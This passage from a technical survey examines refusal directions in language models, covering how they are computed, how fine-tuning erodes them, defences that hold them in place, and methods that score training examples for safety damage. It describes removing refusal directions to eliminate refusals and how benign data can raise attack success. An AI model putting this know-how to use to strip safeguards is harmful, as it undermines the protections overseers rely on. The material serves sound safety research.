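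The similarity between these two numbers is partly coincidence, because the studies computed their directions differently. Khindkar and Povarova fitted a linear classifier to ten prompts of each kind and used the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the direction. With so few prompts, many boundaries would separate the two groups. Their classifier direction for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the difference in means for the same prompts, so changing the method alone can change the direction as much as changing the dataset can.

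Their steering experiment depends less on the classifier because they used differences in means. When they added the harmful-request direction to self-reference questions, the model still refused at least 80% of them but gave a different explanation. Words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording. This supports Joad and colleagues' finding that the source prompts affect how a model refuses even when they barely affect whether it does.

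### Several directions from one dataset

The same source dataset can yield more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts fixed and searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They looked for vectors that make refusal steadily more likely as more of the vector is added, and that, when removed, reduce refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

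They found not just separate directions but whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions consists of every vector

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the vectors b₁ to b_N have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂. The vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, while b₁ and b₂ have a cosine of zero with each other, yet all three affect refusal. The λs cannot be negative because a negative amount of one vector would work against the others.

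Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models they tested. The evidence for the larger cones is weaker, because as the number of dimensions grew, more of the vectors sampled from a cone had little effect when removed, particularly in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, results deteriorated beyond four dimensions.

Directions at right angles may still depend on each other. When the team removed one direction, the activations in later layers also lost some of their alignment with another direction at a right angle to it, because the layers in between combine them. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions u and v pass if, at every layer l,

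cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, u) stays the same when v is removed, and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) stays the same when u is removed

where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation. The team found several directions that met this condition closely and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each additional one had less effect. All the searches aimed at the same example responses, which the team generated using the difference in means, so they may have missed directions that work in other ways.

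The difference-in-means direction also seems to include components that the model does not need for refusal. Removing this direction from Llama 3 8B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 52.8 to 48.7. Removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.0. In all seven models compared, the score was lower after removing the difference-in-means direction than after removing the optimised one.

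Refusal cones make a low cosine similarity between two datasets' directions hard to interpret. One direction might capture irrelevant features of the prompts, or both might lie within the same cone. Similarly, fine-tuning could move activations away from one direction in the cone while the model continues to refuse using another.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found multiple directions in a different way, by comparing a model's activations before and after safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests. At each layer, they then looked for the matrix W and vector b that best predicted the new activation from the old one, x:

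new activation ≈ Wx + b

If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. The team split W − I into components at right angles to each other and ranked them by the size σᵢ of their contribution. They call the first one dominant. To measure how many components matter, they counted the smallest number k for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ

where n is the total number of components and τ is a chosen share of the change. After supervised fine-tuning, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers, while the number peaked around layer 20.

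The dominant direction predicted refusal well in later layers and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Smaller directions responded to the way a request was disguised, such as a fictional setting, a role-play or a demand that the reply open agreeably. Removing one of these smaller directions at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one type of disguised request, but the model still refused the other types. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusals.

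The source dataset also affects these smaller directions, which reflect the particular disguises in the training data. Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach a model to rely on such superficial patterns. A refusal direction built from the plain requests in AdvBench could miss a loss of safety along one of these smaller directions. If the direction is built from disguised requests, a change in how the model handles fiction or role-play might look like a loss of safety.

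### Changing the harmless prompts

The contrast set, meaning the prompts whose average activation is subtracted, can change a direction as much as the harmful prompts can. Joad and colleagues compared two directions in Gemma that start from the same kind of refused request. The usual one subtracts the average for answered harmless requests, and the other subtracts the average for answered harmful requests. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.47. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* found that matching the harmful and contrast sets by topic does not necessarily help.

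More practical evidence comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, who used such directions to restore safety in models that other people had fine-tuned. They computed a direction v from the original chat model, scaled it to length 1, and changed certain weight matrices W in the fine-tuned models to

W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of each matrix's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged, so λ = 0.2 strengthens that part by 20%.

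They formed v in six ways, using three kinds of prompt set and, for each, either one vector throughout the model or a separate vector for each layer. For the first kind, they averaged the activations on all the prompts, with no contrast set. For the second, they subtracted the average for five harmless benchmarks from the average for nine harmful ones. For the third, they sorted prompts by how judges had labelled the original model's responses.

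The table shows average changes in percentage points for eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B and four derived from Qwen3 1.7B. Negative numbers are improvements in every column.

| Prompts and vectors | λ | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, ASR | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast, one vector | 1 (Qwen 0.5) | −2.0 | −1.0 | −5.5 | +9.5 |
| Benchmarks, one vector | 1 | −9.1 | +5.5 | −12.2 | +21.8 |
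| Labelled responses, one vector | 1 | −2.3 | −0.1 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| No contrast, vector per layer | 0.2 | +2.4 | −2.1 | −5.7 | +1.2 |
| Benchmarks, vector per layer | 0.2 | −8.5 | +2.1 | −3.5 | +1.9 |
| Labelled responses, vector per layer | 0.2 | −7.1 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

The benchmark direction gave the largest safety gains in both model families when it used a single vector, but also the most over-refusal. In the Llama models, using a separate vector for each layer preserved nearly all the safety gain with less than half the extra over-refusal. But the version with separate vectors also used a smaller λ and affected fewer matrices, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the prompts.

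Comparing benchmarks with labelled responses, while keeping the type of vector the same, shows the effect of the prompts. In all four comparisons, labelled responses gave a smaller safety gain and less over-refusal. In the Llama models, the safety gain was 1.4 points smaller with a vector per layer and 6.8 points smaller with one vector.

Han and Takahashi also tested changing only the contrast set, replacing the harmless benchmarks with Alpaca instructions for two fine-tuned models where the original patch had worked poorly. In the Llama model, over-refusal went from 4.8 points above the unpatched level to 1.2 points below it, and the ASR reduction grew from 0.5 to 1.1 points. In the Qwen model, over-refusal went from 4.2 points above the unpatched level to 4.5 points below it, but the ASR reduction shrank from 4.6 to 1.6 points.

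This result is surprising because the original harmless benchmarks included borderline prompts from over-refusal tests, which might have protected such prompts from refusal. Han and Takahashi suggest that subtracting the average of these prompts instead pulls the patched model away from its normal behaviour on them.

Two models chosen for their poor results are not enough to show that Alpaca is generally the better contrast set, and a second attempt on such cases would tend to look better anyway. The scores are also uncertain because they come from a majority vote among three language-model judges, which all agreed on only 22.4% of responses. Using a single judge sometimes reversed the sign of the safety change. The over-refusal shifts of 6 and 8.7 points are more convincing than differences of one or two points between the six methods.

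## Reading the directions during and after fine-tuning

Researchers use three methods to measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model. They recompute the refusal direction and compare it with the original, project the fine-tuned model's activations onto the original direction, or project the change in weights onto a danger direction. These methods measure different things, and their results can conflict for the same model.

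### Rebuilding the refusal direction

To rebuild the direction, researchers run the original harmful and harmless prompts through the fine-tuned model. They compute the difference in means at the same layer and token as before, then calculate

cos θ = (r₀ · r_t) / (‖r₀‖ ‖r_t‖)

where r₀ is the original direction and r_t is the direction after t training steps. A cosine of 1 means that the direction has not turned at all. The prompts must stay the same, because a different source dataset would lower the cosine even without any fine-tuning.

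In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this cosine at every layer of three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA for ten passes through 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca instructions. The direction drifted throughout training, but it moved most during the first pass. They attribute this to the loss being highest at the start, which makes the first updates the largest. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers and also large in the deep ones.

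The same training raised the average ASR from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. These averages cover two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of disguised ones. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which can overstate harm. However, GPT-4o also rated the answers as more harmful after the training, with Llama 2's rating rising from 1.2 to 3.3 on a five-point scale.

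Du and colleagues treat an absolute cosine close to 1 as evidence of little drift. By that rule, a completely reversed direction would count as unchanged, so it is safer to keep the cosine's sign.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, make a similar comparison using angles, but for a harmfulness direction instead of a refusal direction. They computed the direction from 48 harmful and 48 harmless cybersecurity requests in five models that can write code. After 600 updates on harmful examples, it was on average 54.4 degrees from the original (a cosine of about 0.58). With the team's defence, SafeHold, the average was 20.4 degrees (about 0.94). SafeHold made the largest difference in Llama 3.2 3B, where the angle was 26 degrees instead of 72.

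The average ASR on harmful coding requests was 95% without the defence and 23% with it, so the models with the smaller angle were safer. But the original models, whose angle is zero by definition, had an average ASR of 52%. The SafeHold models had therefore become safer than the originals while their direction turned 20 degrees, so a larger angle does not always mean a less safe model.

The angle can also be large when the model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained separate linear classifiers on the activations of three of the models before and after harmful fine-tuning, so the classifiers, unlike a fixed direction, could pick up information about harmfulness wherever it had moved. In the late layers of the fine-tuned models, a randomly chosen harmful request still had a more than 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen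 harmless one. Yet these models gave harmful answers to 97–98% of the requests in one test set.

### Projecting new activations onto the original direction

The second reading keeps the original direction and measures the projection of the fine-tuned model's activations onto it. If the projection falls for harmful prompts, those prompts produce less of the signal that accompanied refusal before fine-tuning. This measurement works for a single prompt, unlike rebuilding the direction.

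Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, apply the idea to a refusal cone, using several directions at once. They place k unit vectors at right angles to each other in the columns of a matrix B₀, and measure four quantities:

magnitude = ‖B₀ᵀx‖

alignment = ‖B₀ᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*

interference = ‖B₀ᵀΔx‖ / ‖Δx‖

Here x is the activation on a harmful prompt. The paper defines alignment as the cosine between x and its projection onto the refusal subspace, which simplifies to the ratio above. Δx is the change in x that a training step on the new task would cause, estimated from the gradient. Interference is the length of Δx's projection onto the refusal subspace divided by the length of Δx.

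Measuring drift requires rebuilding the subspace from the fine-tuned model as B_t, so it extends the first reading to several directions. Here ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, which sums the cosines of the k angles between the two subspaces. A drift of 0.31 means these cosines average 0.69.

With a single direction r = (3, −1), the activation (4, 1) has a projection of 3.48 and a length of 4.12, so its alignment is 0.84. The opposite activation, (−4, −1), has the same alignment, although it points away from refusal. Interference is also unsigned, so a training step that strengthened refusal could score as high as one that weakened it.

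The table shows how these quantities changed while Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scaled magnitude to start at 1. The last row comes from a run with their defence, RefusalGuard.

| Training step | Alignment | Magnitude | Drift | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
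| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |
| 1,000, with RefusalGuard | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 12% |

All four quantities changed steadily as ASR rose. Within a single run, though, anything that changes steadily, including the number of training steps, will correlate with ASR, so the comparison between the two runs at step 1,000 is more informative.

The initial alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high, since a random vector would have an alignment of about 0.03. The team used four directions in this model, so 83% of the squared length of a typical harmful activation would lie in four of its 4,096 dimensions. The paper doesn't report the alignment for harmless prompts. If it were nearly as high, much of the 0.91 would reflect something that all prompts share.

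Using several directions reveals a change that a single one could miss. In the original model, each of the four directions accounted for about a quarter of the projection. After ordinary fine-tuning, their shares were 46%, 23%, 17% and 14%. If we combine these shares with the fall in magnitude and treat the averages as one typical prompt, the projection onto the first direction rose by about 7%, so measuring that direction alone would have shown no loss, while the projection onto the fourth fell by two thirds.

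Measured drift also depends on the layer. In this model it was 0.21 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16 and 0.22 at layer 24, peaking halfway through the network. Du and colleagues found that drift in their Llama models tended to keep growing with depth. The studies used different training methods and different numbers of directions, so neither pattern is a reliable basis for choosing which layer to measure in another model.

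Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran a harsher test, fine-tuning models on only ten synthetic harmful examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment and magnitude fell quickly, while drift and interference rose. After LoRA training, ASR on three test sets was between 69% and 75%. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, was no safer, at 70–76%. These results are separate from those in the table above, whose training data the paper does not name.

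Readings taken at the end of the prompt are also limited because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples and estimated the probability that its answer to each of 110 harmful requests would begin with a refusal. For 32 requests this probability was above 90%, yet 22 of those answers included harmful content. Even a perfect measure of the model's initial inclination to refuse would have missed these failures.

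### Projecting the change in weights

The third reading needs no prompts. Wang and colleagues subtract the original weights from the weights at step t and project the difference onto a danger or safety direction:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

They tracked this projection while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, using a low learning rate to keep the trajectory smooth. At first, the projections onto the Aegis and BeaverTails danger directions rose quickly from 0 to about 6, but the Safety Score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, while the score fell sharply to below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed close to zero throughout.

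Wang and colleagues connect this to the safety basin around the original weights. If that is right, the projection can serve as an early warning, because much of the drift occurs while the model still behaves fairly safely. But no single projection value can serve as the warning level for every model. Llama 2 7B also declined slowly and then collapsed on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama 3.1 8B did so on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the danger projections rose throughout training, while the safety projection stayed near zero or became slightly negative.

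The projection grew much less than the amount of training data. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, going from 3,000 to 50,000 examples increased the number of updates almost seventeenfold but raised the final projection onto the BeaverTails direction only from about 8 to 12, so the projection does not simply reflect the number of training steps. Over the same range, the final Safety Score fell from 3.8 to −0.3, or about one point per unit of projection. Early in the Dolly run, the projection had risen by about six units for a one-point fall in the score.

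A projection also combines the size and direction of the drift, since it equals the drift's length multiplied by its cosine with V. A drift of length 20 with a cosine of 0.3 has a projection of 6, and so does a drift of length 60 with a cosine of 0.1, although the second is closer to perpendicular to V. Reporting the length and cosine alongside the projection would distinguish the two.

The danger and safety projections are also hard to compare because the danger directions come from the same kind of training as fine-tuning on Dolly, while the safety direction comes from DPO. A harmless run might therefore align more with the danger direction simply because the two share a training method. A matched control run on safe answers would help to settle this. If benign fine-tuning moved the weights equally far in that run's direction, the rising danger projection would be weak evidence of danger.

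### How the readings can disagree

Two of these readings can give opposite results even in a model whose activations have only two numbers. Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, so the refusal direction is r = (3, −1). The table shows what three changes would do.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Cosine of rebuilt direction with r | Projection of harmful average on r | Distance between the averages along r |
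|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Both averages move by (−2, 0) | 1 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| Harmful average moves by (1, 3) | 0.71 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Harmful average moves to (1.3, 1.9) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

In the second row, both averages shift together, so their difference is still (3, −1) and the rebuilt direction is identical. But the projection of the harmful average onto r has fallen by more than half. Refusal should weaken if the model's later layers respond to the total amount along r, but it might not if they respond to the contrast with harmless prompts.

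The third row shows the reverse. The harmful average moves at a right angle to r, so the rebuilt direction turns by 45 degrees while the projection onto r stays the same. A study that looked only at the rebuilt direction would report substantial drift and miss that the original signal had not weakened.

The last row is probably the most worrying, because harmful and harmless prompts have become almost indistinguishable along r but the cosine is still 1, since it does not depend on length. Researchers can detect this by also reporting the length of the rebuilt difference in means, or by subtracting the projections of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones. The second method only measures drift along the original direction, so detecting the turn in the third row requires rebuilding the direction.

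The weight projection can differ from both, because the effect of a weight change depends on the prompt. A large movement along the danger direction may have little effect on the harmful prompts a researcher tests but affect others the researcher did not think to include.

### Holding the direction in place during training

If drift along these directions causes the loss of safety, then preventing the drift should preserve safety. Du and colleagues tested this with a method called ProCon. They record the projection of each token of the training answers onto the original refusal direction and penalise any change from it:

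loss = task loss + α Σ | r̂₀ · x_t − r̂₀ · x₀ |

where x₀ and x_t are the activations before and during fine-tuning, r̂₀ is the unit vector along the original direction at that layer, and the sum covers all layers and answer tokens. A light penalty has α at 0.1 or 0.2, and a strong one has it at 1 or 2.

A strong penalty throughout training preserved more safety, but the model learned less from the new data. Because most of the drift happened early, the team also tried using the strong penalty only at the start, then fine-tuning normally. This warm-up took about four passes in the Llama models and sixteen in Qwen2. The table gives the average ASR in percent.

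| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

In every version shown, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty did not protect the models simply by stopping them from learning. It also kept the rebuilt refusal direction closer to the original, especially in deep layers. This was not guaranteed, because the penalty applies to tokens in the training answers, while the team rebuilds the direction from the ends of separate harmful and harmless prompts.

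The early penalty had lasting effects. When Du and colleagues kept a very light penalty after the warm-up, ASR changed by only about three points, sometimes for the worse. Training models for the same total number of passes without any penalty made safety worse, so extra training alone cannot explain the benefit.

The method was less reliable when the data included 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Llama 2's ASR was 67% after ordinary fine-tuning, 56% with the light penalty and 40% with the early strong one. Combining the early strong penalty with safety examples lowered it to 15%.

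RefusalGuard takes a similar approach but leaves all the original weights frozen. It trains small edits to the activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT), and penalises the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace:

loss = task loss + λ ‖B₀ᵀ(x̃ − x)‖²

where x̃ is the edited activation. With λ = 0 this is ordinary ReFT, so raising λ changes only the strength of the penalty. In Llama 3.1 8B, ASR was 41% with no penalty, 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, the same as before fine-tuning. The model's score on useful tasks slipped from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749. Alignment was almost bound to improve, since the penalty restricts movement within the subspace. The fall in ASR was not, and the steady response to λ is some of the best evidence that movement in this subspace matters.

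After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples with RefusalGuard, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had an ASR of 0.9–3%. But the task in that test is complying with harmful requests, so a method could achieve a low ASR by failing to learn the examples. Tests on harmless data avoid this problem. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 34–39% with LoRA and 3.5–5% with RefusalGuard. Its accuracy on the mathematics was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard.

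These experiments make it likely that changes along the refusal directions contribute to the loss of safety. They do not show that such changes are the main cause, because neither paper reports a control that penalises changes along a random direction or subspace of the same size. Any penalty that keeps a model's activations close to their original values might preserve some of its original behaviour. If penalising a random direction worked half as well, about half of the benefit would not depend on using the refusal directions.

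Methods that do not constrain the refusal direction can get a similar result. Du and colleagues compared ProCon with SWAT, which shifts early learning into parts of the model where changes do less damage to safety. In Llama 3, SWAT had an ASR of 31%, better than the 38% from ProCon's early penalty. With the same safety examples added to both, ProCon had a slightly lower ASR than SWAT, 9% against 11%. SWAT might still stabilise the refusal direction indirectly.

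SafeHold raises the possibility that cause and effect run the other way, with continued refusal helping to keep the harmfulness direction stable. It penalises changes in the model's first-token probabilities on eight harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse each one completely. Training does not use the angle of the harmfulness direction, yet the direction stayed much closer to the original. A better causal test would restore only the lost component in an already fine-tuned model and measure how much of its refusal came back.

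### From base models to post-trained models

Projecting onto the original direction makes sense only if that direction still has the same role in the changed model. Training a base model into a chat model is a severe test of this, because it changes the model far more than a short fine-tuning run does.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's finished Instruct model, and Tulu 3 SFT, a separate version that had only supervised fine-tuning. They built a refusal direction in each from 128 AdvBench and 128 Alpaca prompts. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. Directions for whether a statement is true were highly similar in all three models, so post-training did not alter every direction this much.

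The team then tested directions from one model in another. They removed each direction while the second model answered harmful prompts, and added it while that model answered harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that opened with a refusal phrase, with the unmodified model's percentage in brackets.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
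|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 17 (21) | 59 (1) |
| SFT | SFT | 79 (99) | 100 (1) |
| SFT | Base | 99 (99) | 85 (1) |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 (98) | 100 (0) |
| Instruct | SFT | 36 (98) | 98 (0) |
| Instruct | Base | 95 (98) | 8 (0) |

The base direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model. The results for the SFT model are harder to interpret, because removing the base direction had no effect, but removing the SFT model's own direction had little effect either. Adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so the refusal mechanisms of the base and SFT models are at least partly related.

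The SFT direction worked much better than the base direction in the Instruct model, even though different organisations had trained the two chat models. This suggests that different post-training recipes can produce similar refusal directions from the same base model.

Transfer from a chat model to its base model works better. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction also affected its base model. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts also align with the chat model's direction inside base models, yet the base Llama model in the table refused only 21% of harmful prompts. A high projection onto an established refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse.

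The same swap would be a useful check on a fine-tuned chat model. If removing the original direction still eliminates most of the remaining refusals, the model still relies on that direction, and a fall in the projection onto it is meaningful. If only removal of the rebuilt direction has that effect, the model now refuses in another way, and a low projection onto the original direction could make it look less safe than it is.

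## Scoring training examples before fine-tuning

Researchers can also use reference directions before fine-tuning to estimate which training examples would weaken a model's safety, then leave those examples out. Ordinary content filters are poorly suited to finding them because most look harmless.

### One update for each example

Wang and colleagues call their score SQSD, short for Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation. For each example z, which consists of a prompt and an answer, they calculate how one step of gradient descent would change each weight matrix that LoRA modifies:

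ΔW(z) ≈ −η (B₀∇_A + ∇_B A₀)

Here A₀ and B₀ are the current LoRA matrices, ∇_A and ∇_B are the gradients of the loss on z, and η is the learning rate. They then compare this update with the danger and safety directions, one matrix at a time, and add up the results:

SQSD(z) = Σₘ [ (ΔWₘ(z) / ‖ΔWₘ(z)‖) · V̂_danger,m − (ΔWₘ(z) / ‖ΔWₘ(z)‖) · V̂_safety,m ]

V̂_danger,m and V̂_safety,m are the parts of the two directions that belong to matrix m, scaled to length 1. Because the update is also scaled to length 1, both terms are cosine similarities and the learning rate cancels out. If LoRA is applied to seven matrices in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, the sum has 224 pairs of cosines.

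Suppose a model had only two such matrices. If an example's update had cosines of 0.05 and 0.02 with the danger direction, and −0.01 and 0.01 with the safety direction, its score would be (0.05 + 0.01) + (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.07. A higher score means that the example would push the weights more towards the unsafe model than towards the safer one. Each matrix counts equally, even one that the example would barely change.

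The score is related to the loss, which is low when a model gives the example's answer a high probability. For a small movement V away from the starting weights θ₀,

L(z, θ₀ + V) ≈ L(z, θ₀) + ∇L(z, θ₀) · V

One gradient step on z changes the weights by Δθ = −η∇L(z, θ₀), so

Δθ · V ≈ η [ L(z, θ₀) − L(z, θ₀ + V) ]

The update therefore points along V if moving the weights by V would make the example's answer more probable. Subtracting the safety version of this formula from the danger version cancels the starting loss:

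Δθ · (V_danger − V_safety) ≈ η [ L(z, θ_aligned) − L(z, θ_harmful) ]

A high score should mean that the answer is more probable under the unsafe model than under the model with extra safety training. For example, a recipe in numbered steps might score highly if unsafe training had made step-by-step answers more probable in general.

This argument is only a rough guide to what SQSD measures. A danger direction is the result of 3,750 updates, which may move the weights too far for the approximation to hold. Scaling each update to length 1 also weakens the connection with loss. So does taking the gradients for the two projections at different weights, which Wang and colleagues chose because safety changes quickly at those points. Computing the two losses directly would avoid the approximation and require no gradients, but they do not report trying it.

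### Why short answers score too highly without scaling

An unscaled projection grows with the size of the gradient, so it can give high scores to short answers, which tend to have high losses and therefore large gradients. Suppose a short answer gives an update of length 10 whose cosine with the danger direction is 0.1, and a longer answer gives an update of length 2 with a cosine of 0.4. Their projections are 1.0 and 0.8, so the short answer ranks first even though the longer answer's update is more closely aligned with the danger direction.

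When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples without scaling the updates, the answers in the top group of 1,000 averaged 12 tokens. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on that group gave an ASR of 13%, while the group in the middle of the ranking gave 41%. They also ranked the examples by answer length alone, and the group with the shortest answers gave an ASR of 1.8%.

### Scores built from smaller reference sets

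SQSD needs thousands of unsafe examples and a separate training run for each direction. An earlier method by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, needs only ten harmful examples. They took these from the illegal-activities category of Pure-Bad, a set of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers that Qi and colleagues assembled in 2023. They paired the same ten requests with safe answers and computed

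score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the gradient on example z, scaled to length 1, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients on the harmful and safe versions. The first product estimates how much training on z would also reduce the loss on the harmful answers. They call the method bidirectional anchoring and use only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually reveal whether the model is refusing.

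Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples. The 100 openly harmful Pure-Bad examples gave 65.8%, so the selected harmless examples raised the ASR about as much. On Dolly, the selected examples gave 53.3% and random ones 8.2%.

Later methods read activations instead of gradients, which takes less computation. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, which they shorten to LARF, first look for the layer that most affects refusal. They multiply the weights of one layer at a time by slightly more or less than 1 and count how many requests the model refuses in an over-refusal set, which contains harmless requests that models sometimes refuse. Changes of 10% or 20% had the largest effect at layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and at layer 18 in Qwen2.5. They then score each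 training example by

score(z) = cos(x, r_unsafe) − cos(x, r_safe)

where x is the activation at the end of the answer. The vector r_unsafe is the average activation for harmful requests with harmful answers from an uncensored model, and r_safe is the average for the same requests with refusals. Since the score equals x̂ · (r̂_unsafe − r̂_safe), LARF in effect projects each example onto a direction that runs from refusing to complying.

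Two teams later gave the name DataShield to different methods. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, use 100 Pure-Bad requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They average the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtract the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers. They call the result the compliance direction. They chose it because their fine-tuned models had become more compliant but could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

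To choose a layer, they calculate what share of the variation along this direction comes from the difference between the two kinds of answer, and take the layer with the highest share. Their score for a training example is

score(z) = (h_training − h_own) · v̂

where v̂ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1, h_training is the average activation over the training answer, and h_own is the corresponding average for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The second term sets a separate baseline for each prompt, so an example scores highly only if its answer is more compliant than the model's usual one.

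Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace h_own with the activation at the last token of the prompt. They checked this shortcut on seven datasets and found that the average score correlated with GPT-4's ratings of compliance (r above 0.9). But for Alpaca and Dolly, they used stock phrases of acceptance and refusal as the answers. The check therefore shows that the score separates complying from refusing, but it does not show that the score can rank the ordinary answers in those two datasets by risk.

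In the other *DataShield* paper, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) wanted scores that do not depend on a single model. They take 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories in an existing safety-training dataset, and pair each with a safe answer and an unsafe one. They run these through Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and read the three layers in each model that most affect refusal. They find those layers using LARF's over-refusal set of 110 harmless requests with alarming verbs, such as a request for ways to "kill time".

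For each model, the team finds the 16 main directions of the activations for the unsafe answers and the 16 main directions for the safe ones. If these directions form the columns of U_unsafe and U_safe, the score is

score(z) = ‖U_unsafeᵀh‖² / ‖h‖² − ‖U_safeᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

where h combines the activations from the three layers at the last token of the example. Each fraction is the share of h's squared length that lies in one of the two subspaces. The final score is the average over the three models. Because the projections are squared, h and −h get the same score, a weakness this method shares with other unsigned readings of a refusal subspace.

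The table shows what each method relies on.

| Method | Unsafe references | Safe references | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 3,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails or Aegis | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, used for preference training | Weight update from one example |
| Bidirectional anchoring | 10 Pure-Bad examples on illegal activities | The same requests with safe answers | Gradient over the first 10 answer tokens |
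| LARF | Harmful requests answered by an uncensored model | The same requests with refusals | Activation at the end of the answer |
| DataShield, Zhang and colleagues | 100 Pure-Bad examples | The same requests with refusals | Average activation over the answer |
| DataShield, Wu and colleagues | 100 examples from 20 categories | The same requests with safe answers | Activations in three models |

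All of these scores can reflect peculiarities of their reference data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LARF depends on the quality and composition of its reference examples, and that they did not look for the best ones. Ten examples about illegal activities are an especially narrow reference set, although He and colleagues suggest that using a single category may help by making the average gradient less noisy.

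### Testing the rankings

To test a score, Wang and colleagues rank the examples in a dataset and form five groups of 1,000, from the highest scores to the lowest. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group with the same settings, then compare the copies' ASR on 550 harmful questions. If the score works, ASR should fall from each group to the next. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, in percent. The last four rows are ablations, each with one part of SQSD removed or changed.

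| Score | Group 1 (highest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, from BeaverTails | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 |
| LARF | 84.18 | 70.91 | 12.73 | 18.91 | 1.09 |
| Bidirectional anchoring | 3.45 | 28.91 | 38.73 | 22.36 | 15.64 |
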